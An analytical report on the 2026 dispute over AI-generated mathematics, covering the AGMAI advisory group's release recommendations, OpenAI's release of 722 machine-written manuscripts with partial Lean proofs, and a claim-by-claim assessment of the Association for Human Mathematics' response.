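The association planned voluntary working groups on problems that its members' pledges cannot solve alone, such as a journal receiving too many machine-written papers from authors who have made no pledge. The main topics are teaching, hiring practices and journal policies. The groups are meant to give departments, journals and professional bodies policy proposals and practical tools.

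The group on hiring perhaps has the most important job, because it could take up Doğan's complaint about publication lists. If a model can help fill such a list in a few weeks, a young mathematician who joins the caucus has a disadvantage in competing for jobs that only hiring committees can remove. On 22 October, Actu Alt Plus still listed the working groups' proposals on all three topics among the things to watch for.

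The communications group has been more visible. After its October text on OpenAI, it responded on 20 November to a mathematician at Anthropic's announcement of an AI-generated Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the Association's *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the group objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. The objection about certainty is weak if the Lean proof has been properly checked. The objection about understanding and responsibility is much stronger, and is close to the medallists' complaint about solutions without understanding.

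The group later described programs that investigate deep mathematical questions as "instruments of power" and called for democratic oversight of the companies that own them. In September its members had offered to help with teaching, hiring and journals. By November they were also warning that the uncontrolled growth of AI companies threatened society.

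## The advisory group and its recommendations of 29 September 2026

The association's pledge rules out advising AI companies, even without pay. On 21 September, nine days after the association announced itself, nine mathematicians offered the companies unpaid advice. On 29 September they published their recommendations, "Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics". They asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, and explained how a company should publish any results from such tests.

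### How the group arose

After the Severe Misalignment statement came out, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They declined and, with OpenAI's agreement, formed their own group and invited others to join. One of the group's nine members is Melanie Matchett Wood, the number theorist who had complained in May about uncredited ideas in the unit-distance proof. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), Wood said that the mathematicians "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to be able to advise any company.

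The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) introduced itself on Tao's blog, in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its members are Wood (Harvard), François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris), Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study), Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge), Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford) and Ravi Vakil (Stanford). Hairer had signed the Severe Misalignment statement and Gowers had declined to, so the members' views of the crisis differed. All of them work at well-known institutions in the United States or western Europe, and Hairer admitted that they "clearly don't form a representative sample" of mathematicians.

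The Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, hosts the group and helps it with computing, legal questions and communications. Under the terms on AGMAI's website, members accept no payment for the work, publish their recommendations and offer them to any company whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics. They have no decision-making power at any company, and each company is responsible for its own decisions. Hairer added that nobody else takes part in the members' conversations and that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public.

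OpenAI therefore cannot use pay to influence the group. But it controls much of what the group can know, because only the company can say what its internal model has produced. Some of the group's advice also seems to have been private, and outsiders can judge only what the group has published. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's announcement of its October release, says the company drew on the group's advice as well as its public recommendations.

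The first task, advising OpenAI on how to release new results, was urgent. On 21 September, OpenAI also reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. The company had begun training the model only on 28 August, and the pace had surprised its own mathematicians. Wood said on 21 September that the field had no established norms for such output, and that it was too early to say what the new ones should be.

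### A request to stop, and rules for companies that do not

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on "proprietary models", a practice the group says it does not endorse. The group uses "proprietary" to mean models that "remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community", not every model that a company owns. OpenAI would have had none of the results it announced between May and September if it had followed this request from the start, because they all came from internal models. The request does not cover anyone who tries an open problem on a publicly available model. Companies normally test a model before releasing it, and the word "advanced" leaves them some room to decide how hard the test problems may be.

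The group then gives three principles for companies that have produced significant results. Companies should release these results responsibly and "as soon as possible". If they publish mathematics that no human yet understands, they must take responsibility for making sure that people come to understand it, and help pay for that work. The work must stay "organic and community led", without direction from the companies.

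The group's request that companies stop testing is consistent with its request that they publish results quickly. The publication rules are for companies that carry on testing regardless, and do not give them permission to do so. OpenAI would have needed the rules even if it had stopped testing on 29 September, because it already had more than 100 results. Keeping those secret would have left mathematicians working for months on problems without knowing that a solution existed.

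The weakness of this arrangement is that a company can follow the rules for release, go on testing and still say it took the group's advice. Hairer had expected companies to spin whatever the group wrote. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) instead emphasizes the opening request, calling it the group's "central premise", though most of the group's detailed advice is about how to release results.

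### Papers that somebody understands and papers that nobody does

The group wants no new procedure for a paper that a mathematician fully understands and takes responsibility for, no matter how much of the proof came from a model. It says the mathematician should take the usual route of a preprint, talks and a journal.

The group's recommendations include separate rules for papers "not yet understood by anybody". The group considers it one of the most important norms in mathematics that authors understand their argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The separate rules are a real concession, because they let a company publish without meeting that norm as long as it makes up for this in other ways. The Leiden working group had made no such exception and wanted human authors to answer for every paper. AGMAI, however, was advising a company with more than 100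 results waiting. Mathematicians might need years to master all the proofs, so insisting on the old norm would have ruled out a quick release.

The boundary between the two kinds of paper is slightly unclear. The group's heading refers to papers that nobody understands, but the text below it covers output that "the people who prompted the AI systems" do not understand. An outside specialist might well understand a proof that the company's staff cannot follow. The group does not make clear whether such a paper still needs the special treatment, though the company could solve the problem by finding a specialist willing to take responsibility for the paper.

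### What a company should publish with a proof

Many of the advisory group's recommendations match complaints about OpenAI's earlier releases. The advisory group says companies should search the literature for ideas related to those in a proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. For the non-sofic group, OpenAI would have to cite the 2016 and 2019 papers even if Astra had not drawn on them.

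The group also says that a model should rewrite each proof as an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, without the wordy reasoning and invented terminology that can make machine proofs almost unreadable. The group assigns this work to the companies because language models can do much of it easily. Where the models fall short, companies must still do the best they can and then support the mathematicians who finish the work.

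Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, had doubted that companies needed such advice. He wrote that they could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been "interested in the slightest". This is a fair point about citation and exposition, since OpenAI employs mathematicians who know how to write a paper. However, the group added a public list that anyone can use to check the next release.

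The group wants companies to deposit results in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls. Each paper should have a permanent identifier, so that others can cite it, a record of later changes and, ideally, space for comments. OpenAI had to correct both its announcement and a paper after its August release, and such a record would show readers what changed and when. The group also strongly recommends that companies stop using mathematical results to market their models, because of the "substantial negative externalities" for mathematicians. These are harms to people who had no part in the decision, such as a specialist who has to spend a week working out whose ideas are in a paper.

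For every result, the group recommends that the company name the model and publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and at least a summary of the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The group also encourages companies to release the unedited output.

It also asks for formal proofs "as far as possible". These should come with a challenge file for comparator, the tool that tests whether a Lean file proves the intended theorem. Ideally, they should also include data linking each statement in the paper to its formal counterpart, which would make it easier for an expert to confirm that the two match. If formalization would cause an unacceptable delay, the company may publish first but should state clearly what a computer has checked. It could report, for example, that the formal proof assumes some accepted standard results.

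Finally, companies should document how they came to use AI on each problem. A company that releases many results at once should also publish a document that lists them all, explains how it chose the problems and gives the number of comparable problems that its models tried and failed to solve. Barro had asked in August about failures. The number matters because 100 solutions from 200 attempts would show a far more reliable system than 100 from 10,000.

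The rule about how AI came to be used would cover the rumour that prompted OpenAI to pursue the Millennium problems, but not Buckmaster's question about whether the company had trained its model on his Codex sessions. The group's demands for the initial release include the prompts but not the training data, so a company could meet them all without resolving the most serious suspicion in the Navier–Stokes affair.

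### Paying for understanding

Even when a proof is correct, properly cited and fully formalized, nobody may know why it works, so the group wants companies to fund the people who will study it. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, a review on a Spanish blog about computational logic, mentions grants and conferences as possible forms of support. Existing nonprofit institutions with established procedures for distributing money would choose the projects, rather than the companies or the group. The amount of support should depend on how important and complex the results are. Gowers had earlier made a similar proposal to give credit to the people who explain AI solutions, whereas the group wants them to receive money.

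The nonprofits would keep companies from steering the research directly, but the companies would still have picked the problems. If there is money for studying OpenAI's solutions and little for other questions, some mathematicians will switch to studying those solutions, no matter how independent the committee that pays them is. The Leiden working group had worried about this kind of influence on what mathematicians choose to study.

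### Access to the models

The recommendations end by addressing access to powerful models. According to Alonso, the group calls for equitable access so that science does not divide into a hierarchy of those who have the best models and those who do not. Capucci (2026), who liked the recommendations, summed up this part in a Mastodon post, saying that companies would help mathematics more if they just gave all mathematicians equitable access to their most capable models.

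Opening up a model to every mathematician is also one way to comply with the request at the start, since the model would no longer be "proprietary" in the group's sense. Outsiders could then run it and see how often it fails. But wider access would probably lead to more machine-made proofs. It would do little about the medallists' fear that solutions are arriving too fast for anyone to learn from them, and it would not satisfy the association, which objects to the tools themselves.

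### What the consultation can show

AGMAI put a feedback form on its website on 21 September and promised not to publish anyone's answers without permission. It received more than 600 replies before issuing its recommendations eight days later. The group wrote that the replies had informed the recommendations and that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported them.

A plurality is the largest group, but not necessarily a majority. For example, 40% support for the recommendations would be a plurality if 35% of respondents wanted stricter rules and 25% wanted none. The word "clear" suggests a comfortable lead but gives no percentage, and outsiders cannot check the count because the replies are private.

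The respondents were also self-selected. By 22 September, the Severe Misalignment statement had about 13 times as many signatories as the form had respondents. Mathematicians who think nobody should advise AI companies had an obvious reason to ignore the form, as did those who saw no problem with OpenAI's conduct. The replies are decent evidence that several hundred people cared enough to answer within days, and that rules like these had more support among them than any alternative, but they do not show what mathematicians in general think.

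They are even less useful for measuring support for the request to stop. The group asked how to release results responsibly, with OpenAI's unpublished solutions as the example, which presupposes that the results exist and will come out. Someone who wanted all such testing to end could have given the same answer about citations as someone who was delighted by it.

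## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026

OpenAI published its results on 6 October 2026, a week after the advisory group issued the recommendations. In September the company had mentioned more than 100 solved problems. It now posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It sorted them into 372 "result families", its term for groups of papers on related results. The manuscripts came from the same internal model as the Navier–Stokes proof, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

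### One prompt and about three hours

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas about 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the company's chatbot. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at $100 to $1,000 per result. At that rate, the 372 results would have cost between $37,000 and $372,000, plus whatever OpenAI spent on failed attempts.

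By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions from some 4,000 attempts, or 6%. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The earlier problems may have been easier, and OpenAI's October announcement does not explain how it chose the 4,000, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model got worse.

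Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. Most of the others are general proofs, which have to cover every case.

The subjects range across most of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. One of the combinatorics papers concerns how many colours it takes to paint every point of the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven colours are enough and four are too few. The model's paper rules out five, which leaves six or seven.

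Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. He gave the example of a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and the new one replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but many computer scientists had suspected that no algorithm could beat n log n.

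### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. Its zeros, the values of s at which the function equals 0, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood zeros, they all lie in the vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros in this strip all lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, and that region narrows higher up.

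In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. As a result, the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is off by at most about x^(7/8). For example, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, and the error in the estimate is at most around 10^70. The full Riemann hypothesis, for which a mathematician at Anthropic announced a Lean proof in November, reduces this bound to around 10^40.

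The October theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... It rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that number theorists had been working around for decades.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. The method seems to depart less from earlier work. The model built a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of small primes, and described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

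This theorem was one of two exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure. A human edited the write-up for readability, and Leech and colleagues infer that the model needed far more than three hours to find the proof.

### A case of the Hodge conjecture

The other exception was a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. The full conjecture is one of the Millennium problems and concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, as x² + y² = 1 defines a circle. Such a shape may have many dimensions and contain smaller shapes, only some of which are defined by polynomial equations. Topologists sort the smaller shapes into classes that stay the same under bending and stretching. The British mathematician William Hodge devised a test that every class that comes from equations passes. He conjectured that, conversely, every class that passes the test is a combination of classes that come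 from equations.

Abelian varieties are shapes of this kind whose points can be added together, much like hours on a clock. The simplest are the surfaces made by gluing together opposite edges of a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is a square, the surface has an extra symmetry, because a quarter turn maps the square to itself. Mathematicians call such extra symmetries complex multiplication, or CM. The model's proof is for the abelian varieties that have as many of these symmetries as possible, while the Millennium problem concerns far more shapes.

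### How much of it a computer has checked

Published figures for the share of the release with formal proofs differ partly because of what was counted. Xena, the blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reported in November that around 45% of the 722 manuscripts, or about 325, came with at least some Lean code. Leech and colleagues instead counted problems with a complete formal proof and found 42%, or about 156 of the 372. If a family has three manuscripts and the only Lean file proves a side result, it adds one manuscript to Xena's count but nothing to Leech and colleagues' count. The figures also depend on the date, because OpenAI promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them.

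The Lean code accompanying a paper may not prove the paper's main result. Xena estimated that, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the file proved more than that. The blogger had the impression that OpenAI released the manuscripts while some of the formalizations were incomplete.

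The formal statement of the zeta theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, so an expert can quickly see that it is the right theorem. An outsider has repeated the check. A formal proof about the Hodge conjecture would be much harder to judge because the library lacks the necessary definitions. One recent attempt just to state the full conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code.

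By mid-November nobody had systematically tested all the Lean files in the release, although the blogger had no reason to expect failures. Such tests can require a powerful computer. When the blogger tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI warned readers about the papers without formal proofs. It wrote in the repository's introductory file, the README, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as *OpenAI Math Collection* notes, and promised to fix any problems quickly. Constantin also reports that a mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that OpenAI had properly checked everything.

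### The sign error and the papers that depended on it

The first problems appeared within a day, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, such as a plus that should be a minus. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had a Lean proof.

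By 10 October, 14 more papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level. This brought the total, including withdrawals, to 17 of 722, a little over 2%. The true error rate could easily be higher, because specialists could have read only a small part of the release closely in four days.

The withdrawals also show how a mistake can spread when a model writes hundreds of papers that build on one another. The release includes an answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for solutions in whole numbers. The model extended this answer to solutions in fractions, such as those of y² = x³ − 2. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results in the release, both of which Leech and colleagues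 described as unconfirmed. If either is wrong, the proof fails even if the rest of it is correct. Four papers in the release also cite the zeta theorem, but that theorem has a formal proof.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI made only a short claim about what the release does for mathematics. It said it wanted the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics", which is partly a hope about what other people will do with the papers. It also called the results "this progress", taking for granted that they already were progress. The association denied that they were the next day.

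In the same announcement, the company defended the practice that the advisory group had asked it to stop. It said it wanted to give scientists the best available AI and was working to "responsibly release" the model behind the results. It thought it was "important to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models" in mathematics and elsewhere in science because this would help it develop tools for those fields faster.

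This argument has some merit, because a company has to test a model before releasing it, and exercises with known answers cannot show whether the model can do research. But it does not explain why the test needed 4,000 problems, or why outside mathematicians could not use the model during the test. The advisory group has warned that research on internal models "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI in effect answered that the gap is temporary, but it gave no date for closing it.

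OpenAI continued to use internal models for mathematics, and one of them disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The model constructed a space that can be matched continuously, but not smoothly, with the four-dimensional sphere. As with some papers in the October release, the formal proof covers less than the manuscripts. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean checked one such space, while the papers say there are infinitely many.

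### How the release compares with the recommendations

OpenAI said that the recommendations had informed the release. The table compares the two.

| The advisory group's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Said it was important to continue | No |
| Publish results as soon as possible | Published 722 manuscripts a week later | Yes |
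| List all results, explain the choice of problems and report failures | Published a catalogue and the approximate number of problems tried | Partly |
| Keep a record of changes | Kept earlier versions public and announced withdrawals | Yes |
| Use scholarly repositories that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page and said it was exploring alternatives | No |
| Give each paper a permanent identifier | Gave each paper its own citation block | Partly |
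| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases | Partly |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible and state what they cover | Provided Lean code for under half the manuscripts, with a general warning about the rest | Partly |
| Publish prompts, time, cost and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Gave an average for computing and summaries for ten results | Mostly no |
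| Stop using results as marketing | Announced them in more modest terms than in August | Partly |
| Pay for human understanding, with nonprofits choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Partly |
| Give mathematicians equitable access to the best models | Said it was working on releasing the model | No |

Several of these verdicts are open to argument. On citations, the release looks better than OpenAI's August papers in at least some cases. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts' collection, has a favourite technique that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant part of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart", and he found the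 solutions deeply creative. This is only one mathematician's experience, though, and OpenAI's promise to improve citations and exposition next time suggests that the company knew many papers fell short.

The choice of GitHub is a clearer failure. Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, owns the site, and OpenAI decides what stays on the page that holds the papers. OpenAI has promised to keep every version, but the advisory group wanted a scholarly archive so that nobody would have to rely on such a promise.

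OpenAI disclosed least about how the model found the results. Leech and colleagues counted ten proofs that came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts; the rest had neither. The advisory group had asked for this information about all 372 results. Leech and colleagues also objected to calling the summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of the reasoning and not the reasoning itself.

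The computing figure is also hard to use. It is an average, so it doesn't show which theorems took little computing time and which took days. Other laboratories can't compare it with their own measurements, because an hour of ChatGPT Pro is a unit of a product that OpenAI sells. This is partly why the estimated cost per result ranges from $100 to $1,000. The figure also gives the product some publicity, although the announcement contains nothing like the boast in August about problems that had seen no progress for a decade.

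OpenAI closely followed some of the technical advice on formal proofs. The repository has a folder of challenges for comparator, the checking tool that the advisory group had recommended, and the file for Lech's conjecture is in that folder. Comparator can confirm that the file proves Corollary 5.4, but a reader still has to notice that the corollary is not the conjecture. If OpenAI had listed beside each paper which of its theorems Lean had checked, it would have prevented the confusion.

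It is also unclear how much work OpenAI did after receiving the recommendations. The repository dates the zeta paper 30 September and the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem 6 October, but these may only be the dates when the write-ups were finished. The model may have found both proofs earlier.

### The advisory group's reaction and the promised funding

According to Constantin, the advisory group called the release "the beginning, not the completion". This fits the group's principle that a company publishing mathematics nobody understands must help people to understand it. The group had said a week earlier that it did not endorse the testing, so its remark does not amount to approval of how OpenAI got the results.

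OpenAI promised to fund "a series of workshops, conferences, and special programs" on understanding major results produced by AI, and to share more soon. It did not say how much it would give or who would choose the topics. If OpenAI chooses them, it will be steering the research in the way the recommendations were meant to prevent.

Aaronson had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. Studying each result family for one week, one after another, would take more than seven years. Many of the minor results would need less time, but a 199-page proof about the zeta function would need considerably more.

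## The association's statement of 7 October, claim by claim

When OpenAI announced the release, it called the results progress and said the advisory group had given it advice. The association challenged both points the next day in an eight-sentence statement of about 200 words. The statement's facts are mostly right, but several of its conclusions go further than those facts support, especially the claim that OpenAI showed "total disregard" for scientific norms.

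### Who signed it and where it appeared

The Association for Human Mathematics posted the statement on its website, with its Communications Working Group as the only signatory. The working group did not mention a vote or any other approval by the members, so a few volunteers could have drafted the text in a day, with or without consulting the others.

On its home page, the AHM writes that it represents mathematicians "who share these values". Its members have accepted the two required pledges, but these concern only their own work and writing. A mathematician could keep both pledges and still think the zeta theorem was a great advance. The size of the membership therefore doesn't show how many people agree with the statement.

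Many mathematicians probably first saw the text on Terence Tao's blog, where he reposted it the same day. Tao labelled it a guest post by the Association for Human Mathematics, filed it under "opinion", and noted that AI had converted it from another file format. This does not conflict with the association's pledge, because converting a file is not writing.

The repost does not show that Tao agreed with the statement. On 21 September he had published the announcement by AGMAI, the advisory group, with a similar note above it. A day later he reposted the essay in which Hairer defended joining that group and saw no sense in "simply ignoring the AI labs and refusing to talk to them on principle". The association wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and its pledge counts unpaid consultation as work. It would be hard to agree with both Hairer and the association, so Tao seems to have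 been sharing different sides of the argument.

### What kind of claim each sentence makes

The table takes the eight sentences in order.

| | What the working group wrote | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI, which is defending several kinds of lawsuit, has released manuscripts "purporting to contain solutions" to high-profile problems | Fact |
| 2 | "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" | Fact |
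| 3 | OpenAI claims to get its legitimacy from the advisory group, which opened by opposing tests on internal models | Fact |
| 4 | By ignoring the group's "central premise", OpenAI has shown "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" | Fact and judgement |
| 5 | Mathematicians have "a particular vision of progress", informed by history and by their field | Judgement |
| 6 | The association rejects the claim that the release "advances our subject" and urges scepticism about this way of publishing | Judgement and request |
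| 7 | Releasing "over 700 files at once" demonstrates power and not scholarship | Fact and judgement |
| 8 | Mathematicians should "discontinue their work with OpenAI" and return to a science centred on human understanding | Request |

Some of these labels are debatable. The sentence about a vision of progress, for example, is worded as a fact about mathematicians, but checking it would first require deciding whose vision counts. The sentence about not having asked is easier to accept, since OpenAI chose the roughly 4,000 problems and has not mentioned any request from mathematicians to solve them.

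The word "high-profile" in the first sentence is fair. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 372 problems among the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models, and consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal. The AI ranking is weak evidence, but any specialist would consider the zeros of the zeta function a well-known subject.

The word "purporting" is more loaded. On 7 October it was reasonable for papers that had no formal proof and that hardly anyone had read. It casts too much doubt on the results with complete formal proofs, although Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

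### The lawsuits

The working group wrote that OpenAI was defending itself against accusations of "illegal plagiarism, copyright infringement, and trademark dilution".

The part about copyright is easy to confirm. In August 2026 wikiHow, a website of how-to guides, sued OpenAI under the Copyright Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to Esfandiari (2026), in *WikiHow Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT’s Use of Its How-To Library*. Newspapers had sued as well. Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI* mentions "a heap of lawsuits" that other newspapers had filed before USA Today's publisher sued on 8 October, the day after the statement. The publisher and several of its subsidiary papers accused OpenAI in a New York federal court of training ChatGPT on their copyrighted articles.

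Trademark dilution needs more explanation. Two days before the statement, a California software company sued OpenAI over the name of the model Astra. Law360's *OpenAI's 'Astra' Name Causes 'Reverse Confusion,' Co. Says* reports that the company was already using the name and alleges "reverse confusion". Ordinarily, confusion means that customers think a newcomer's product comes from an established firm, but in reverse confusion the newcomer is so much better known that people take the earlier user of the name for a copycat.

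Dilution is a different complaint, which only the owner of a famous brand can make under US federal law. The owner must show that someone else's use of the brand is likely to make it less distinctive or harm its reputation, but not that anyone was confused. The New York Times made this complaint when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, arguing that the companies damaged its trademarks by attaching them to inaccurate text. The association's wording fits that lawsuit much better than the one about Astra, provided the newspaper was still pursuing the claim in October 2026.

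"Illegal plagiarism" does not match any legal claim. Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own, and it is mainly an offence against the rules of scholarship. US copyright law protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. If the key step of a model's proof comes from an old paper, completely reworded and without a citation, that is therefore plagiarism but probably not copyright infringement. Reprinting a whole newspaper article without permission may infringe copyright even if the journalist is named. The closest law to the scholarly rule is a part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that restricts removing an author's name and similar information from a work.

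The working group may have been using "illegal plagiarism" loosely to mean copying without permission, which would repeat the charge of copyright infringement. The group may also have been thinking of mathematicians' complaints about credit, which concern scholarship, not law. In August, Scientific American reported that mathematicians had found one of OpenAI's results less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from two earlier papers. Melanie Matchett Wood, a member of the advisory group, told The Harvard Crimson in September that mathematical output from AI "often includes plagiarism". She listed this among the ways it falls short of academic standards, along with unclear writing and the lack of anyone willing to take responsibility.

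The lawsuits concern news articles, how-to guides and brand names, so they have little bearing on whether the 722 manuscripts are good mathematics. They would be more relevant to an argument about training data, since a company that used newspapers' articles without permission may have done the same with mathematicians' papers. The working group did not make that argument. It mentioned the lawsuits between dashes in the opening sentence, where they mainly affect the reader's opinion of OpenAI before the release comes up.

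### What OpenAI said about the advisory group

In its October announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had been consulting the advisory group "to develop best practices" and had used the group's advice and public recommendations "to inform how we release these results". OpenAI did not claim to derive its legitimacy from the group, nor did it write that the group had approved the release or the tests behind it.

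AGMAI had also been careful to prevent that impression. On its website, it calls itself "one possible channel of communication" between mathematicians and the industry, and it leaves each company responsible for its own decisions.

In September, however, OpenAI had described the group's role more grandly. According to *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), the company presented the group as a bridge to mathematicians and the public that would give mathematicians a say in how the company went forward. By describing its nine advisers this way, OpenAI was asking for some trust on their account.

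OpenAI's account in October was also selective. OpenAI named the group in the second paragraph of its announcement and linked to the recommendations, but did not tell readers that the recommendations begin with a request to stop the testing that had produced the results. Someone who read only the announcement would conclude that OpenAI had consulted independent experts and mostly followed their advice. Hairer had expected companies to spin the group's advice, and omitting the main point of disagreement is a mild example of this.

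The association's claim therefore misstates OpenAI's words, but it may plausibly explain why OpenAI mentioned the group so early. The working group could have more easily defended a claim that OpenAI was borrowing the advisers' reputation.

### How the recommendations open

The working group also wrote that the advisory group had opened by saying that companies "should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models". This is accurate in substance. AGMAI begins its recommendations by noting that some companies test advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It explains that it wrote its advice with this situation in mind, and adds that "ideally" the companies would not run such tests. At the end of the opening paragraph, it writes, "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models".

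The association's paraphrase is a little firmer than the original, because "should not" sounds more like a rule than "ideally" or "we ask". But its word "internal" is arguably clearer than "proprietary", since a company can own a model and still sell access to it.

More importantly, the working group left out the sentence explaining that the advisers had written their advice on the assumption that such testing goes on. Without that sentence, a reader cannot tell that most of the document is about how to publish the results.

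### Whether OpenAI ignored the "central premise"

The association's most serious accusation is that OpenAI ignored the "central premise" of the advisory group's position. Whether that is right depends on how the request to stop testing relates to the group's principle that companies should release significant results "as soon as possible".

The association has a good case for giving priority to the request. The advisers put it first and introduced it with the words "We want to state clearly from the start". The principle about early release begins with an "if" and applies only to companies that have produced significant results. A company that honoured the request would publish the results it already had and then have little further use for the rules. On this reading, the rules are a fallback, which OpenAI adopted while rejecting the request. It did so openly, writing in its announcement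 that it was important to continue evaluating internal models on mathematics.

There is also good evidence against reading the request to stop testing as the premise of the recommendations. The advisers listed three "overarching principles" behind them, and stopping the tests is not one of the three. All three concern what companies should do with results once they have them, including paying for people to understand them. The group's first task was also to help OpenAI publish results it already had. The recommendations assume that companies are already testing their models, and the request to stop is more like an objection to that assumption.

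On this second reading, the advisers wanted OpenAI to publish the manuscripts. Withholding the results out of respect for the opening request would have broken the first principle. The association has a stronger complaint against the tests than against the release, but it does not separate the two.

It is unclear how much testing OpenAI did after receiving the request on 29 September. It had reported solving more than 100 long-standing problems on 21 September, and on 6 October it claimed about 234 full solutions and many partial ones. The two counts may use different standards, and OpenAI may have found many of the additional solutions before 29 September. OpenAI's stated plan to continue supports the association much better than the dates do, but the working group did not quote that plan.

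When OpenAI announced the advisory group on 21 September, it also wrote that advising on the pace of its internal mathematical work would not be one of the group's responsibilities, as Сизов reports. The advisers were still free to offer such advice, and did so in the opening paragraph of the recommendations. OpenAI can fairly answer that it never promised to follow advice on this subject. But the association probably thinks the exclusion makes matters worse, because OpenAI wanted help with publishing its results while keeping for itself the decision about how fast to produce more.

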